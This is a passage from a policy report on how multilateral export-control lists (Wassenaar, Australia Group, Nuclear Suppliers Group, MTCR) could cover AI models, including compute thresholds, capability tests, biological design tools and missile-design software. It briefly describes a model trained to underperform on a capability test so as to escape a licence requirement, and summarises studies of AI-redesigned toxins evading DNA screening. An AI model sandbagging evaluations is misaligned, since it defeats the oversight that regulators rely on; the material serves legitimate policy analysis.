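| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.8% |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 0.46% |

The compute needed to match a given AI model halves about every four and a half months, which is roughly a sixfold gain in efficiency each year. The EU took more than eleven months to apply Wassenaar's December 2024 changes. If a compute threshold for AI models took eleven months to apply, developers could match the model that members had in mind with less than a fifth of the threshold on the day the entry took effect in Europe. Wassenaar's limit for computers rose about 93-fold over some seventeen years, while a sixfold annual gain would reach the same factor in about two and a half years.

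The sixfold figure is an estimate of overall progress, and the gain for a particular military skill could be larger or smaller. The threshold would still cover the largest new models, which tend to be among the most capable available. So it would be more useful for slowing the spread of the newest models than for keeping a particular dangerous ability out of foreign hands.

Members could write the entry with a threshold that is divided by six each year. After three years, the entry would cover any model above 4.6 × 10²³ operations, including old ones that had used their compute much less efficiently. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations in the first year would by then be listed, even though it had not improved. A threshold based on the date of training would avoid this, but the exporter would have to prove the date. The United States and China have each drafted their own threshold wording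 for national lists.

#### Measured capability

An entry could instead set a minimum score on a test. It would then cover a small, efficient model that fell below a compute limit, and exclude a large one that performed poorly at the relevant task.

Some entries on the Wassenaar list already rely on tests. The entry for hard body armour refers to a protection level in a US standard from July 2008, or to equivalent standards. To test a plate against the standard, a laboratory fires specified rounds at it and records whether they go through. Members could refer to a dated AI test in the same way if they could agree on one.

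An AI test would be harder to standardise because a model's score depends on the instructions, tools and time that the testers give it, and also varies by chance. Suppose an entry covered any model that completed a simulated attack in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a long-run success rate of 60 per cent would score below five in about one in six tests, and would then appear not to need a licence. With a hundred attempts and a threshold of fifty, it would fall short in fewer than 2 per cent of tests, but each test would cost ten times as much.

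The exporter might run the test itself, and it would benefit from a low score. A developer could train a model to refuse the test's tasks, and the customer could later retrain it to perform them. Members could publish the tasks so that exporters could classify their own models, but developers could then prepare for those exact tasks. If the tasks were secret, a government laboratory would have to test every model that might be near the limit. The UK and US institutes that tested Kimi K3 could do some of this work, but many of Wassenaar's 42 members have no comparable body.

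#### Training data

Brockmann argues that training data can reveal a model's purpose. This suggests a third kind of entry, which might cover models trained on specified military data, such as radar recordings of listed aircraft. Such an entry would work best for narrow models with labelled data.

A test based on training data is much less suitable for a general-purpose model, whose training text may include weapons manuals, military history and news reports among trillions of other words. If any military material were enough, the entry would cover almost every large language model. Members could set a minimum quantity, such as 10,000 labelled images of tanks, but a developer could avoid it by training on 9,000 good ones or generating the images by computer. Officials also usually cannot recover a full list of training data from a model's weights.

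A combined entry might be more workable. Members could use compute to decide which models need testing and a capability test to decide which need a licence. A separate entry could cover narrow models based on their data. This would reduce the number of tests, but a model that reached the same ability with unusually little compute would not be tested.

### The intrusion software entries

Wassenaar has already listed one kind of software by its function. In December 2013, the members added entries for "intrusion software" after reports that companies had sold hacking tools to governments that used them against dissidents and journalists. The term covers programs specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and to extract data or make the computer run someone else's instructions.

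The members listed the systems and programs for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not list the intrusion software itself. Doing so would have made anyone with an infected laptop a possible exporter.

Security researchers objected most strongly to the control on technology. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes an exploit, a small program that takes advantage of it, and explains to the software's maker how the exploit works. The maker and the colleagues who help may be in other countries, so the entry, read literally, could require a licence for that explanation. Waiting for a licence would leave users exposed to the flaw, and a researcher could hardly name every recipient in advance during an emergency.

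The dispute intensified in May 2015, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to apply the entries. Researchers and technology companies submitted hundreds of comments, most of them critical. The bureau held back the rule, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the entries.

The members agreed the main changes in December 2017. The amended text excludes "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology controls, although governments keep the right to check that exporters are complying. It also exempts programs that only deliver updates authorised by a system's owner or administrator. The EU had added the controls to its list by the end of 2014, but the United States did not put them into effect until March 2022, more than eight years after the members first agreed them.

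The amended software entry may already cover some AI models. It applies to programs specially designed or adapted to create, direct or deliver intrusion software. A general coding model that can write an exploit was probably not specially designed to do so. A model retrained to produce working exploits is a much closer fit, even if the company sells it to network defenders, because the exemptions for disclosure and incident response apply to technology but not to software. A researcher could therefore email a foreign software maker an account of a flaw without a licence, but might need one to send the model that found it. If the company published the model's weights without restrictions, the public-domain exemption would apply.

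The case shows that members can agree to list software without a numerical threshold. But correcting the wording took them four years, even though the field was small and organised enough to explain the problem. An entry for AI models would affect many more people, including academics and outside testers who share models to look for dangerous behaviour.

### The US control on geospatial imagery software

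The United States tried a much narrower approach in January 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) placed a temporary national control on one kind of AI software, which analyses pictures of the Earth's surface such as satellite photographs. The Bureau (2020) required a licence to export it to any country except Canada because the software might provide "a significant military or intelligence advantage".

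According to Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes New 0Y521 Control on Certain Machine Learning* (2020), the entry covered software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model often used to recognise images. The network had to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery and point clouds, which are three-dimensional maps made of measured points. The software also had to let a user mark examples of an object on screen, adjust those examples for scale, colour and rotation, train the network on them, and then find similar objects by matching their rotational patterns.

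The specification was clear enough that an engineer could check a program against it in an afternoon. But a developer could easily avoid it by leaving out the on-screen marking tool and loading examples from a file, because the entry applied only to programs that met all its conditions. The entry covered software that trains a network, so a company that exported only the trained network could argue that it did not apply. The law firm Akin Gump suggested that machine-learning experts comment on the definitions and on foreign availability, which are also two of Wassenaar's selection criteria.

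The temporary control was meant to lead to an international one. It lasted one year. Hogan Lovells' *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) explains that the government could extend it only if it submitted a proposal for multilateral controls. Without an extension or a permanent entry, the software would fall to EAR99, the lowest level of control under the US regulations.

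The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the control for a second time, so the United States had presumably made its proposal by January 2021, in time for the first extension. Russia has vetoed additions to the Wassenaar list since 2022, according to Akin Gump's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), but other governments had probably had about a year to consider the proposal by then. Any objections they had are confidential.

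Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Extended for Geospatial Imagery Software* reports that the second extension ran until 5 January 2023. The Wassenaar list agreed a month earlier has no entry for the software in its computer category, so the American attempt to add one there had apparently failed. Unless the bureau extended the control again or created a permanent US entry, the software was then classified as EAR99, and American companies could export it to most countries without a licence.

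## The Australia Group's lists and software for chemistry and biology

In November 2020, ten months after its control on geospatial software, the United States proposed a national control on software for machines that make DNA. This time it persuaded a regime to follow, and the Australia Group added the software to its lists in August 2021. No other entry on those lists comes closer to covering biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological structures. Most of these models still fall outside the entry because it applies only to software for one kind of machine.

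### Five lists with two software entries

The Australia Group calls its five lists the Common Control Lists. Only two of them have a software entry.

| List and edition | What it covers | Software entry |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons precursors (October 2025) | 91 chemicals | None |
| Chemical manufacturing equipment (March 2026) | Nine kinds of plant equipment, such as reactors, valves and pumps, and toxic gas monitors | Dedicated software for the gas monitors |
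| Biological equipment (October 2025) | Eleven kinds of equipment, from containment facilities to peptide synthesisers | Software for nucleic acid synthesisers |
| Human and animal pathogens and toxins (March 2026) | 57 viruses, 22 bacteria, 2 fungi, 22 toxins and related genetic material | None |
| Plant pathogens (November 2022) | Bacteria, fungi and other agents that attack crops | None |

The gas monitor entry in the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) covers monitors that can detect chemical warfare agents or listed precursors at less than 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre of air. It also covers monitors designed to detect chemicals that block cholinesterase, the enzyme that nerve agents attack. A factory making nerve agents would need such monitors to protect its workers. An AI model built only to interpret a listed monitor's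 readings would probably count as dedicated software. The entry does not cover a model that proposes new toxic molecules, because that model has nothing to do with the monitor.

Both equipment lists control software only "where specifically indicated", whereas Wassenaar's categories usually have a general entry for programs specially designed for the machines in them. The Australia Group's approach leaves gaps even for ordinary software. In 2024, for example, members added automated peptide synthesisers, which join amino acids into chains. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024), the machines could by then make chains of more than 100 amino acids, and most listed protein toxins are longer than that. The members did not add a software entry for these machines, so a program that designed a toxin and ran a peptide synthesiser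 to make it would not be listed, although a similar program for a DNA synthesiser would be.

The other lists name substances. The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) identifies each precursor by name and registry number, and covers any chemical with the same structural formula. A model can propose a production route that uses an unlisted chemical, and members can respond only by adding that chemical to the list. They can be slow to do this even when no AI is involved. They listed several precursors in February 2020 but did not add dipropylamine, which is useful for making some of them, until 2023.

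The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) also covers genetic elements, such as genomes and plasmids, that code for a listed toxin or for certain genes of a listed organism. It covers these elements even when they are chemically synthesised. The group's *List of Plant Pathogens for Export Control* (2022) deals with crop diseases. Neither list mentions software, but both matter for design tools because they define which products made from a design are listed.

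### The control on synthesiser software

Besides synthesisers, the software entry mentions assemblers, which join short strands of DNA or RNA into longer ones. A program must be both "designed for" listed machines of this kind and "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". One example of a functional genetic element is a gene that works once it is inside a cell.

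US officials wanted the control because a country could use such software to get around the controls on pathogens. A weapons programme normally needs a sample of an organism or its genetic material, and the lists cover both. The notice that put the control into US law (Federal Register, 2021) explains that someone with the right machine and software could generate pathogens and toxins without acquiring any listed material.

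The US proposal appeared on 6 November 2020, and four organisations or individuals commented on it. The group's provisional agreement of May 2021 became final on 6 August, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Final Rule Expanding Controls on Export of Biotechnology Software* (2021). The process took nine months. The controls probably affected few companies. The US government expected only 15 additional licence applications a year, and American exporters generally do not need a licence to send the software to other members of the group.

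One respondent objected to the words "capable of" because a program might be able to do something that its developer never intended and that an exporter might not know about. The bureau replied that a control on software designed specifically to generate pathogens and toxins would be "far too narrow". Almost nobody would market software for that purpose, and a weapons programme could use ordinary software.

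The bureau could make the second condition broad because the first is narrow. Many programs can design a gene, but far fewer are designed for a listed synthesiser. The first condition also excludes a stand-alone design model, which produces a sequence as text that a user can enter into any suitable machine or send to a company that makes DNA to order. Read literally, the second condition excludes such a model too, because it can design a genetic element but cannot build one.

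Another respondent supported the link to the machine for a different reason. Manufacturers could write software for benchtop synthesisers that checks each requested sequence and rejects dangerous ones. If the software were easy to obtain, someone could study it and disable the check. This argument concerns programs that run the equipment and would not justify controlling a model that only suggests what to make.

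The entry covers more software than it did in 2022, although its wording has not changed. The Australia Group list of November 2022 covered machines that made strands longer than 1.5 kilobases with an error rate below 5 per cent. The October 2025 list reduced the length to 0.5 kilobases and removed the error-rate condition, so software for many machines that make shorter strands or more errors was automatically listed too. Members probably agreed to this change in 2025, since the US rule implementing their decisions of 2023 and 2024 does not mention it.

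### Applying the lists to a protein design model

Suppose a German company has trained a model to design enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. The model takes a description of a reaction and returns several amino acid sequences, each with a DNA sequence that codes for it. A laboratory in a country outside the Australia Group wants the model's weights so it can run the model on its own computers.

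The software entry does not apply because the company did not design the model for a synthesiser. This is true even if the model could design a dangerous protein. The company can probably send the weights without a licence unless the end use or the customer gives cause for concern.

The company then develops a package that connects the model to a benchtop synthesiser that makes strands of up to 800 units. Under the 2022 list, these strands would have been too short for the machine to need a licence. The machine is now listed, and the package is designed for it and can both design and build a gene, so the company needs a licence for the package. This applies even if the company sells the package only for making laundry enzymes, because the entry does not mention pathogens or toxins.

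The company might instead send the weights and the connecting program in separate transfers. The weights are still not designed for the machine. The connecting program is designed for it, but only passes on sequences that something else has designed. On a literal reading, neither meets both conditions. An official could respond that the company had sold one product in two parts, and the group's definition of software covers a collection of several programs. The outcome would probably depend on whether the company marketed the two together.

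Technology controls become relevant if the company retrains the model on laboratory measurements of how changes to a listed toxin affect its strength. The Australia Group list covers technology "directly associated with" listed pathogens, toxins and equipment. This wording looks broader than the "required" test in EU law, which covers only part of such information. The measurements themselves would fairly easily meet the Australia Group's wording, as long as nobody had published them.

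Even if the weights count as information, they are harder to classify as controlled technology. Technology must also be "necessary" to develop, produce or use a product, and the company could point out that people made the toxin long before the model existed. An official could reply that the product is the stronger version, which nobody could have developed as easily without the model. A university with a similar model might qualify for the exemption for basic scientific research if it aimed to learn how the toxin enters cells. A German official would apply the EU's wording, because the group expects members to control technology only as far as their own laws permit.

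### AI in the plenary statements

The chair's statement from the Australia Group (2024) plenary mentions artificial intelligence once, in a list of topics that also includes synthetic chemistry, DNA synthesis and automation. The statement from the Australia Group (2025) plenary devotes a sentence to AI, in which participants noted its benefits and risks. The 2026 statement repeats that sentence almost word for word. Much of the surrounding text is also the same, so the repetition does not show that discussions had stalled. None of the three statements announces a proposal, a working group or a deadline concerning AI.

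Brockmann describes two Australia Group meetings outside the plenary: a permanent meeting of technical experts on new technologies, and an Implementation Meeting where licensing and policy officials decide most changes to the lists, usually without needing the plenary's approval. He considers the group the most consistent of the four regimes at agreeing such changes, and Russia, which is not a member, cannot block them. He also says that controls on emerging technologies are inherently difficult to write while the characteristics that might define an item are still changing quickly.

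In 2024 the members revised the factors they consider when they change a list. The Australia Group publishes four:

- whether anyone has used or sought the item for chemical or biological weapons;
- whether it has significant potential for such use;
- whether a control would hinder the spread, development, production or use of the weapons;
- whether a control would be reasonably practical to implement and enforce.

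The factors are not binding, and they explicitly cover software. Unlike Wassenaar's criteria, they do not call for a clear and objective specification. A design tool could satisfy them more easily in that respect, although an entry without such a specification would be hard to enforce. A member could also propose a control because of a tool's potential, before anyone has misused it. The third factor is the main difficulty, because a control would do little to hinder a weapons programme that could download the same model, or a similar one, from a public website.

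The Australia Group's 2026 statement also reports "updates" to the lists "in response to the changing threat landscape", but does not describe them. In late July, six weeks after the plenary, the group was still posting the October 2025 editions of its biological equipment and precursor lists. By then the plenary had not led to a published change in the biological equipment list, where a design tool would most naturally go. The chemical equipment and pathogen lists have editions from March 2026, and the only change marked in the pathogen list for that month is the removal of one virus. Members may have agreed the March changes at or after their January meeting in Prague, and the June statement may have been reporting those changes.

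The 2025 statement reported both updates and "the addition of new items", but the 2026 statement mentions only updates. This is another small clue that members only revised existing entries in 2026. They could still have agreed a change in June that the group had not published by late July, so an addition concerning AI is unlikely but possible.

### Proposals to control design tools and their data

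Some commentators want the group to move faster. *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025), an opinion article in The Strategist, urges Australia to make AI a priority in the group's work and to consider domestic reforms on DNA synthesis and new chemical compounds. It argues that governments should not wait for a catastrophe to act. The article does not call for the group to list design tools, and it presents no data on how much they help an attacker.

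The simplest way to list design tools would be to remove the link to a machine from the existing software entry. The entry would then cover any program capable of designing a functional genetic element. Laboratories worldwide use such programs to plan routine experiments, and many of them contain no AI. The 2020 objection to the phrase "capable of" would be much stronger, because nothing else in the entry would limit its scope.

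A narrower entry could describe particular abilities, such as predicting which changes to a listed virus would help it spread or escape immunity. Drafters could adapt a definition from the pathogen list, which controls some genetic elements that could "endow or enhance pathogenicity" and includes transmissibility, host range and resistance to medical treatment among the relevant traits. Officials would need a way to test a model for these abilities without producing dangerous designs themselves. They would also have to decide how accurate a prediction must be, since a model that is right slightly more often than chance may be of little practical use.

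Members could also control the data. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), a policy article in *Science*, proposes sorting biological data by risk. Most data would stay open, but only approved researchers could access a narrow set of new data on dangerous pathogens. The United States has tried to control data indirectly. In January 2025 it began requiring licences for some advanced flow cytometers, which measure individual cells, and some mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by mass. It did so partly because these instruments generate large amounts of data suitable for training design tools.

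Developers have already tried voluntarily leaving sensitive data out of training. The Arc Institute, a US research organisation, trained its open-weight genome model Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. *Open-weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (2025) tested this precaution by retraining Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The retrained model was better at predicting the sequences of related viruses it had not seen. It also gained some ability to identify versions of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

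A score of 0.6 is too low to be of much use to a weapons programme. But the experiment shows that leaving out data offers limited protection once the weights are public, because someone else can add the data later. The viral sequences were public too, so an export control on them would have come too late. Controls on data would work better for unpublished measurements that few laboratories can make, such as how specific mutations affect the spread of a virus between mammals.

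### Openness, published weights and medical use

Academic biologists routinely share models with colleagues abroad. If the group listed a design tool as software, a university would need a licence to send the weights to a partner in a non-member country, even for basic research. The public-domain exemption would still let the university publish the weights without a licence. The rule would therefore encourage cautious laboratories to post models online that they might have preferred to share with only a few trusted partners.

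Many of the most concerning models are already online. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, assessed 57 leading tools for potential misuse and placed 13 in its highest category. Eight of those were fully open. A new list entry could affect only later versions that developers kept private.

Medical use is a stronger objection to controlling design tools than to controlling most listed equipment. A researcher developing a vaccine may need to predict how a virus will mutate, and an attacker could use the same prediction. In 2020 one respondent to the US proposal made a similar point about biological equipment, much of which is also used to make vaccines, medicines and food. The US replied that trade between members of the group generally needs no licence. That is less reassuring for scientists in Africa and South-East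 Asia, where most countries are outside the group and would need some of the same tools to respond to an outbreak.

These burdens would be easier to accept if few licences were needed. The United States expected 15 applications a year for synthesiser software and 40 for peptide synthesisers. An entry covering widely used design models would probably lead to far more applications, and licensing officers would have to judge research plans instead of a machine's specifications.

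### How much danger do the tools add?

Experts disagree about the studies published in 2025 and 2026 partly because some test what a model can design and others test whether a person can carry out the laboratory work.

King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models*, used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They started from a small, well-understood virus and retrained the models on its relatives. They tried to make about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of these outcompeted the original virus in laboratory tests. The result goes beyond earlier evidence on single proteins by showing that a model can design a working viral genome. But the researchers were experts with a well-equipped laboratory, and viruses that infect people are usually larger and more complicated.

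*Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) examines whether design tools could help someone buy dangerous DNA. Companies that make DNA to order often use software to compare each order with known threats. The researchers used openly available models to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants. The screening software failed to detect many of them. After an update, it detected about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so the study shows a weakness in screening but not that the redesigned toxins would have harmed anyone.

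Another concern is that general-purpose chatbots might guide a beginner through the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use chatbots and the internet, and the other only the internet. Participants attempted harmless tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. In the chatbot group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, but that difference could have been due to chance.

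The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn many beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about the chatbots of late 2026, which are considerably better. It also provides little evidence about biological design tools, which mainly help people who already know what to do with a sequence. The opinion article in The Strategist does not separate the risk of chatbots helping novices from the risk of design tools helping experts. It cites AI companies' warnings that their most advanced models could help novices make biological and chemical weapons, but an export control on protein design models would do little to reduce that risk.

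The design studies give governments more reason to worry about skilled users than about beginners. They also suggest that DNA production is still a useful place to intervene, since King's team had to make its genomes and Wittmann's variants would be harmless until someone ordered them. The Australia Group's existing control on synthesisers applies at that point, but a buyer can order DNA from a supplier without owning one. The pathogen list covers exported DNA that codes for a listed toxin, but a supplier may not recognise a redesigned version, and it is unclear how much a protein can differ from the listed toxin and still count as it.

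## The nuclear and missile lists and weapon design software

The Australia Group lists software for only two kinds of equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) list more software, but most of those entries cover programs that run machines or missile parts. The MTCR's Item 16, unusually, covers software for designing missiles. Outside Wassenaar's Munitions List, no entry comes closer to naming software for weapon development, and Item 16 probably already covers a few narrow AI models.

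### The Trigger List and the dual-use list

The NSG has two control lists, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes as INFCIRC/254. The Trigger List, in Part 1, covers items made for nuclear use, and the dual-use list, in Part 2, covers items that also have other uses.

The Trigger List covers nuclear material and equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, such as reactors and plants for enriching uranium. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group's overview of its work, explains that the list is so named because exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The entries are illustrative, so governments have some room to interpret them.

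The dual-use list is narrower and more technical. The group calls it definitive and includes only items that it considers "significant" and "controllable". Its six sections cover industrial equipment, materials, equipment for separating uranium isotopes, equipment for making heavy water, test equipment for developing nuclear explosives, and components of those explosives.

The Trigger List covers software as part of the technology associated with its items. A model trained to keep one enrichment plant's centrifuges at the right speed could therefore fall under it, but a chatbot that can explain how centrifuges work is not tied to a particular plant or machine. Items from this list make up the EU's nuclear category, where software remains controlled even if it is published.

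### Software in the dual-use list

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023) contain eight software entries.

| Entry | Software covered | Equipment it serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.D.1 | Programs specially designed or modified for using the equipment | Industrial equipment, such as certain robots, presses and furnaces |
| 1.D.2 | Programs specially designed or modified for developing, producing or using the equipment | Machine tools |
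| 1.D.3 | Programs that let electronic devices work as a numerical control unit | Machine tools |
| 3.D.1 | Programs specially designed or modified for using the equipment | Isotope separation equipment, such as balancing and filament winding machines |
| 3.D.2 | Programs, keys or codes specially designed to enhance or release performance | Frequency changers that are not on the list |
| 3.D.3 | Programs, but not keys or codes, specially designed to enhance or release performance | Frequency changers that are on the list |
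| 5.D.1 | Programs, keys or codes specially designed to enhance or release performance | High-speed cameras and imaging devices that are not on the list |
| 5.D.2 | The same | High-speed cameras and imaging devices that are on the list |

An edition from four years earlier, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), has the same eight entries. The amendments that the Nuclear Suppliers Group has explained since then mostly concern physical items. They include forming machines in 2022, according to the IAEA's *Comunicación recibida de la Misión Permanente de la República Argentina* (2022), and turboexpanders in 2025. The group has also adjusted its entries for catalysts and composite tubes.

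The group relaxed its general rule on software in 2019. A company with a licence to export a machine no longer needs a separate licence for the minimum software required to install, run or repair it. The same applies to bug fixes that do not improve the machine's performance.

The entries do not depend on how a program works, so some AI models could already fall under them. For example, the list covers robots that can withstand a radiation dose of more than 50,000 gray. If a company trained a vision model to steer one of these robots around a plant that reprocesses spent fuel, entry 1.D.1 would probably cover the model, because it was designed for using a listed robot. But the list exempts software in the public domain, so the company could publish the weights without a licence.

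Three of the entries cover keys and codes as well as programs. A frequency changer regulates the electricity supply to a motor, including the motors of uranium centrifuges. A manufacturer can sell one with a software limit that keeps its performance below the listed level, but a customer with the right code can remove the limit, so the NSG controls the code too.

These entries offer a small clue about whether "software" includes model weights. The list defines software as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression" and does not mention weights. A key is not a program, and the drafters mentioned it separately instead of relying on the word "software". Members could do the same for weights if they wanted to be sure that an entry covered them.

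An official could instead treat weights as technology. The list's examples of technical data include models and formulae but not algorithms, which the EU's list does mention. For the robot, the result would probably be the same, because the weights contain what the robot needs to navigate. For a general-purpose model, the exporter could again argue that no identifiable part of the weights is required for any listed item.

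### Codes that simulate a nuclear explosion

Weapons laboratories use computer programs, usually called codes, to calculate how a nuclear device behaves as it explodes. The NSG's dual-use list has no entry for these codes. Its section on test equipment covers flash X-ray machines, high-speed cameras and instruments for hydrodynamic experiments, which study how solid materials flow under extreme pressure. The only software entries in that section concern the cameras, so a laboratory could need a licence for software that unlocks a camera's full speed but not, under this list, for a program that predicts what the camera will record. The next section, on detonators, firing sets and other weapon components, has no software entries.

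The technology controls only partly fill this gap. They cover information tied to a listed item, such as a detonator, and could apply to a program that models only that item. But the list covers components, not complete nuclear explosive devices, so an official could not tie a simulation of the whole device to any listed item.

The NSG's overview does not explain the omission. One likely reason is that governments keep these codes secret, so there is no ordinary trade in them to license. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help other countries make nuclear weapons. An entry broad enough to cover civilian software that models similar physics would be hard to enforce, because scientists use such software to study stars, meteorite impacts and fusion energy. It might fail the group's test that an item should be controllable.

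Entry ML21 of national military lists comes closer to covering weapon design codes. The EU version adopted in 2009, in the *List of Defence-Related Products*, covers software specially designed for "modelling, simulation or evaluation of military weapon systems". Like the UK's list, it separately covers software for determining the effects of nuclear weapons. A program that estimates blast damage to a city clearly calculates effects, but one that models the device itself fits the wording about weapon systems better because it calculates what happens inside the weapon.

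In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts access to information about the design of nuclear weapons. A laboratory that trained a neural network on the results of a secret weapons code would face those secrecy rules before it applied for an export licence. The same would probably be true in other nuclear-armed states. A gap in the NSG's list therefore does not mean that a laboratory can freely export such a model. The gap matters more for a company that builds a simulation from public physics, because its program might not count as secret or as specially designed for a weapon.

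### The missile Annex and its two categories

The MTCR has a single list, called the Annex, with items numbered 1 to 20. Three of the numbers are currently unused. Items 1 and 2 make up Category I, and the rest make up Category II.

Item 1 covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. These include ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, large drones and civilian rockets that launch satellites. The payload threshold roughly reflects the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Item 2 covers major subsystems for these rockets and aircraft, such as rocket stages and guidance sets. MTCR members should normally refuse to export these Category I items, and should never export factories for making them.

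The limits apply to what a missile could do, which may differ from what its maker advertises. Engineers can often trade payload for range, because a missile with a lighter load flies further. A missile advertised as carrying 350 kilograms for 400 kilometres belongs in Category I if it could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

Category II covers parts, materials, test equipment and some complete systems that have the range but not the payload. Governments decide on these exports case by case, but should normally refuse if they judge that the buyer intends to use the item to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

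### The software entries in the Annex

Many items in the Annex have their own software section. MTCR (2024), the March 2024 edition, has four software entries for navigation alone. The table shows the entries most likely to matter for AI models.

| Item | Subject | Category | Main software covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete rockets and unmanned aircraft | I | Programs for running their factories, or for coordinating several subsystems |
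| 2 | Complete subsystems | I | Programs for running their factories, or for operating parts such as guidance sets |
| 9 | Navigation | II | Programs for using listed instruments, and integration software that combines their readings |
| 10 | Flight control | II | Programs for using listed control systems and their test equipment |
| 16 | Modelling, simulation and design integration | II | Programs for analysing and designing Category I systems |
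| 17 | Stealth | II | Programs for analysing how well a design hides from radar and other sensors |

Most of these programs run inside a missile or in the factory that makes it, and a narrow AI model could do some of the same jobs. For example, a missile's navigation system may combine satellite signals with measurements of the missile's acceleration. A note to the Annex gives Kalman filtering, a statistical way of combining uncertain measurements, as a common form of integration software. The note does not limit the entry to Kalman filtering, so a neural network that did the same job for a listed navigation system could also be covered.

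Items 16 and 17 cover programs that engineers use before a missile is built, Item 16 for the design as a whole and Item 17 only for stealth.

### Item 16

*Modeling and Design Software*, a chapter from an early MTCR handbook, describes Item 16 as covering software specially designed for the "modelling, simulation, or design integration" of Category I systems. A model in this older sense is a set of equations representing a missile's physics, and a simulation uses them to predict its flight. Design integration means checking that the parts work together. For example, a heavier engine moves the missile's centre of gravity, so the guidance system has to compensate.

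According to a note, modelling includes "in particular the aerodynamic and thermodynamic analysis of the systems", meaning analysis of how airflow and heat affect them. Engineers can use such programs to find many faults before they build anything, so they need fewer flight tests, which are expensive and easy for other countries to detect.

The entry has changed little. Its title is almost the same in the MTCR handbook (2017), and the cover of the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2023) lists no changes that year to this or any other software entry.

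Item 16 sets no minimum speed, accuracy or size for the software, so it covers a crude program written for a listed missile as well as a very accurate one. The numerical limits apply to the missile, whose payload and range officials can compare with 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres. A similar entry for AI models could therefore avoid the problems of measuring training compute, but it would cover only models designed for a particular kind of weapon.

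MTCR members also kept Item 16 although companies outside the regime made the same kind of software. The early handbook lists 18 countries that produced it, including China and Israel, neither of which is a member today. Governments therefore do not always treat foreign availability as decisive, although the availability of Chinese AI models is still an argument against listing similar ones.

The entry is in Category II even though the missiles it concerns are in Category I, so the regime does not ask members to refuse nearly every export of the software. National law can be stricter. *Classification Details*, a copy of the matching entry in the US dual-use list, marks the software as "subject to the ITAR", the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers. The ITAR also cover software for modelling guidance sets, according to *Classification Details* for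 that entry. An American company would therefore have to treat a covered AI model as a military export.

### A neural network for missile aerodynamics

Suppose a company makes a ballistic missile that can carry 600 kilograms for 500 kilometres, which puts it in Category I. To predict how it will fly, engineers need to calculate the force of the air on it. The standard formula is

F = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the missile's speed and S is a reference area, usually its cross-section. C is a coefficient that depends on the missile's shape and speed and on its angle to the airflow. The first three values are fairly easy to find, but C is not. Engineers can measure it in a wind tunnel or use a program that calculates the airflow around the missile, which may take hours for each set of conditions.

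Ten speeds, ten angles and ten positions of the steering fins make 1,000 combinations. If each takes four hours to calculate, one computer needs 4,000 hours, or more than five months. The company trains a neural network on the results, and the network takes a fraction of a second to estimate C for conditions between those calculated. Engineers can now simulate thousands of flights in an afternoon. The company wants to send the network to an engineering firm abroad.

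Item 16 probably covers the network, because the company trained it to do aerodynamic analysis, which the note mentions, and the missile exceeds both limits. The network also passes the "specially designed" test whether officials look at its purpose or its effect, because the company built it for this missile and its estimates would be of little use for a missile with a different shape. The entry does not require a program to contain equations, so it does not matter that the network learned the airflow from examples.

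The company could object that the weights are numbers and not a program. The objection would not help much if the company also sent the short program that runs the network, because an official could treat the two as one piece of software. If it sent only the weights, an official could apply the technology controls instead, because the weights contain specific information about how a listed missile behaves in flight. The 1,000 results used to train them also contain such information.

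The company has a better argument if it started with someone else's network, because the early text of Item 16 and the US entry both cover "specially designed" software without adding "or modified". If the company downloaded an open-weight model of airflow around aircraft and retrained it on the missile, it could say that it had only modified a civilian product. An official could reply that the retrained model has an ability the original lacked, and that the company designed this ability for the missile. The official's reply seems stronger, but a government that reads "specially designed" strictly might accept the company's argument.

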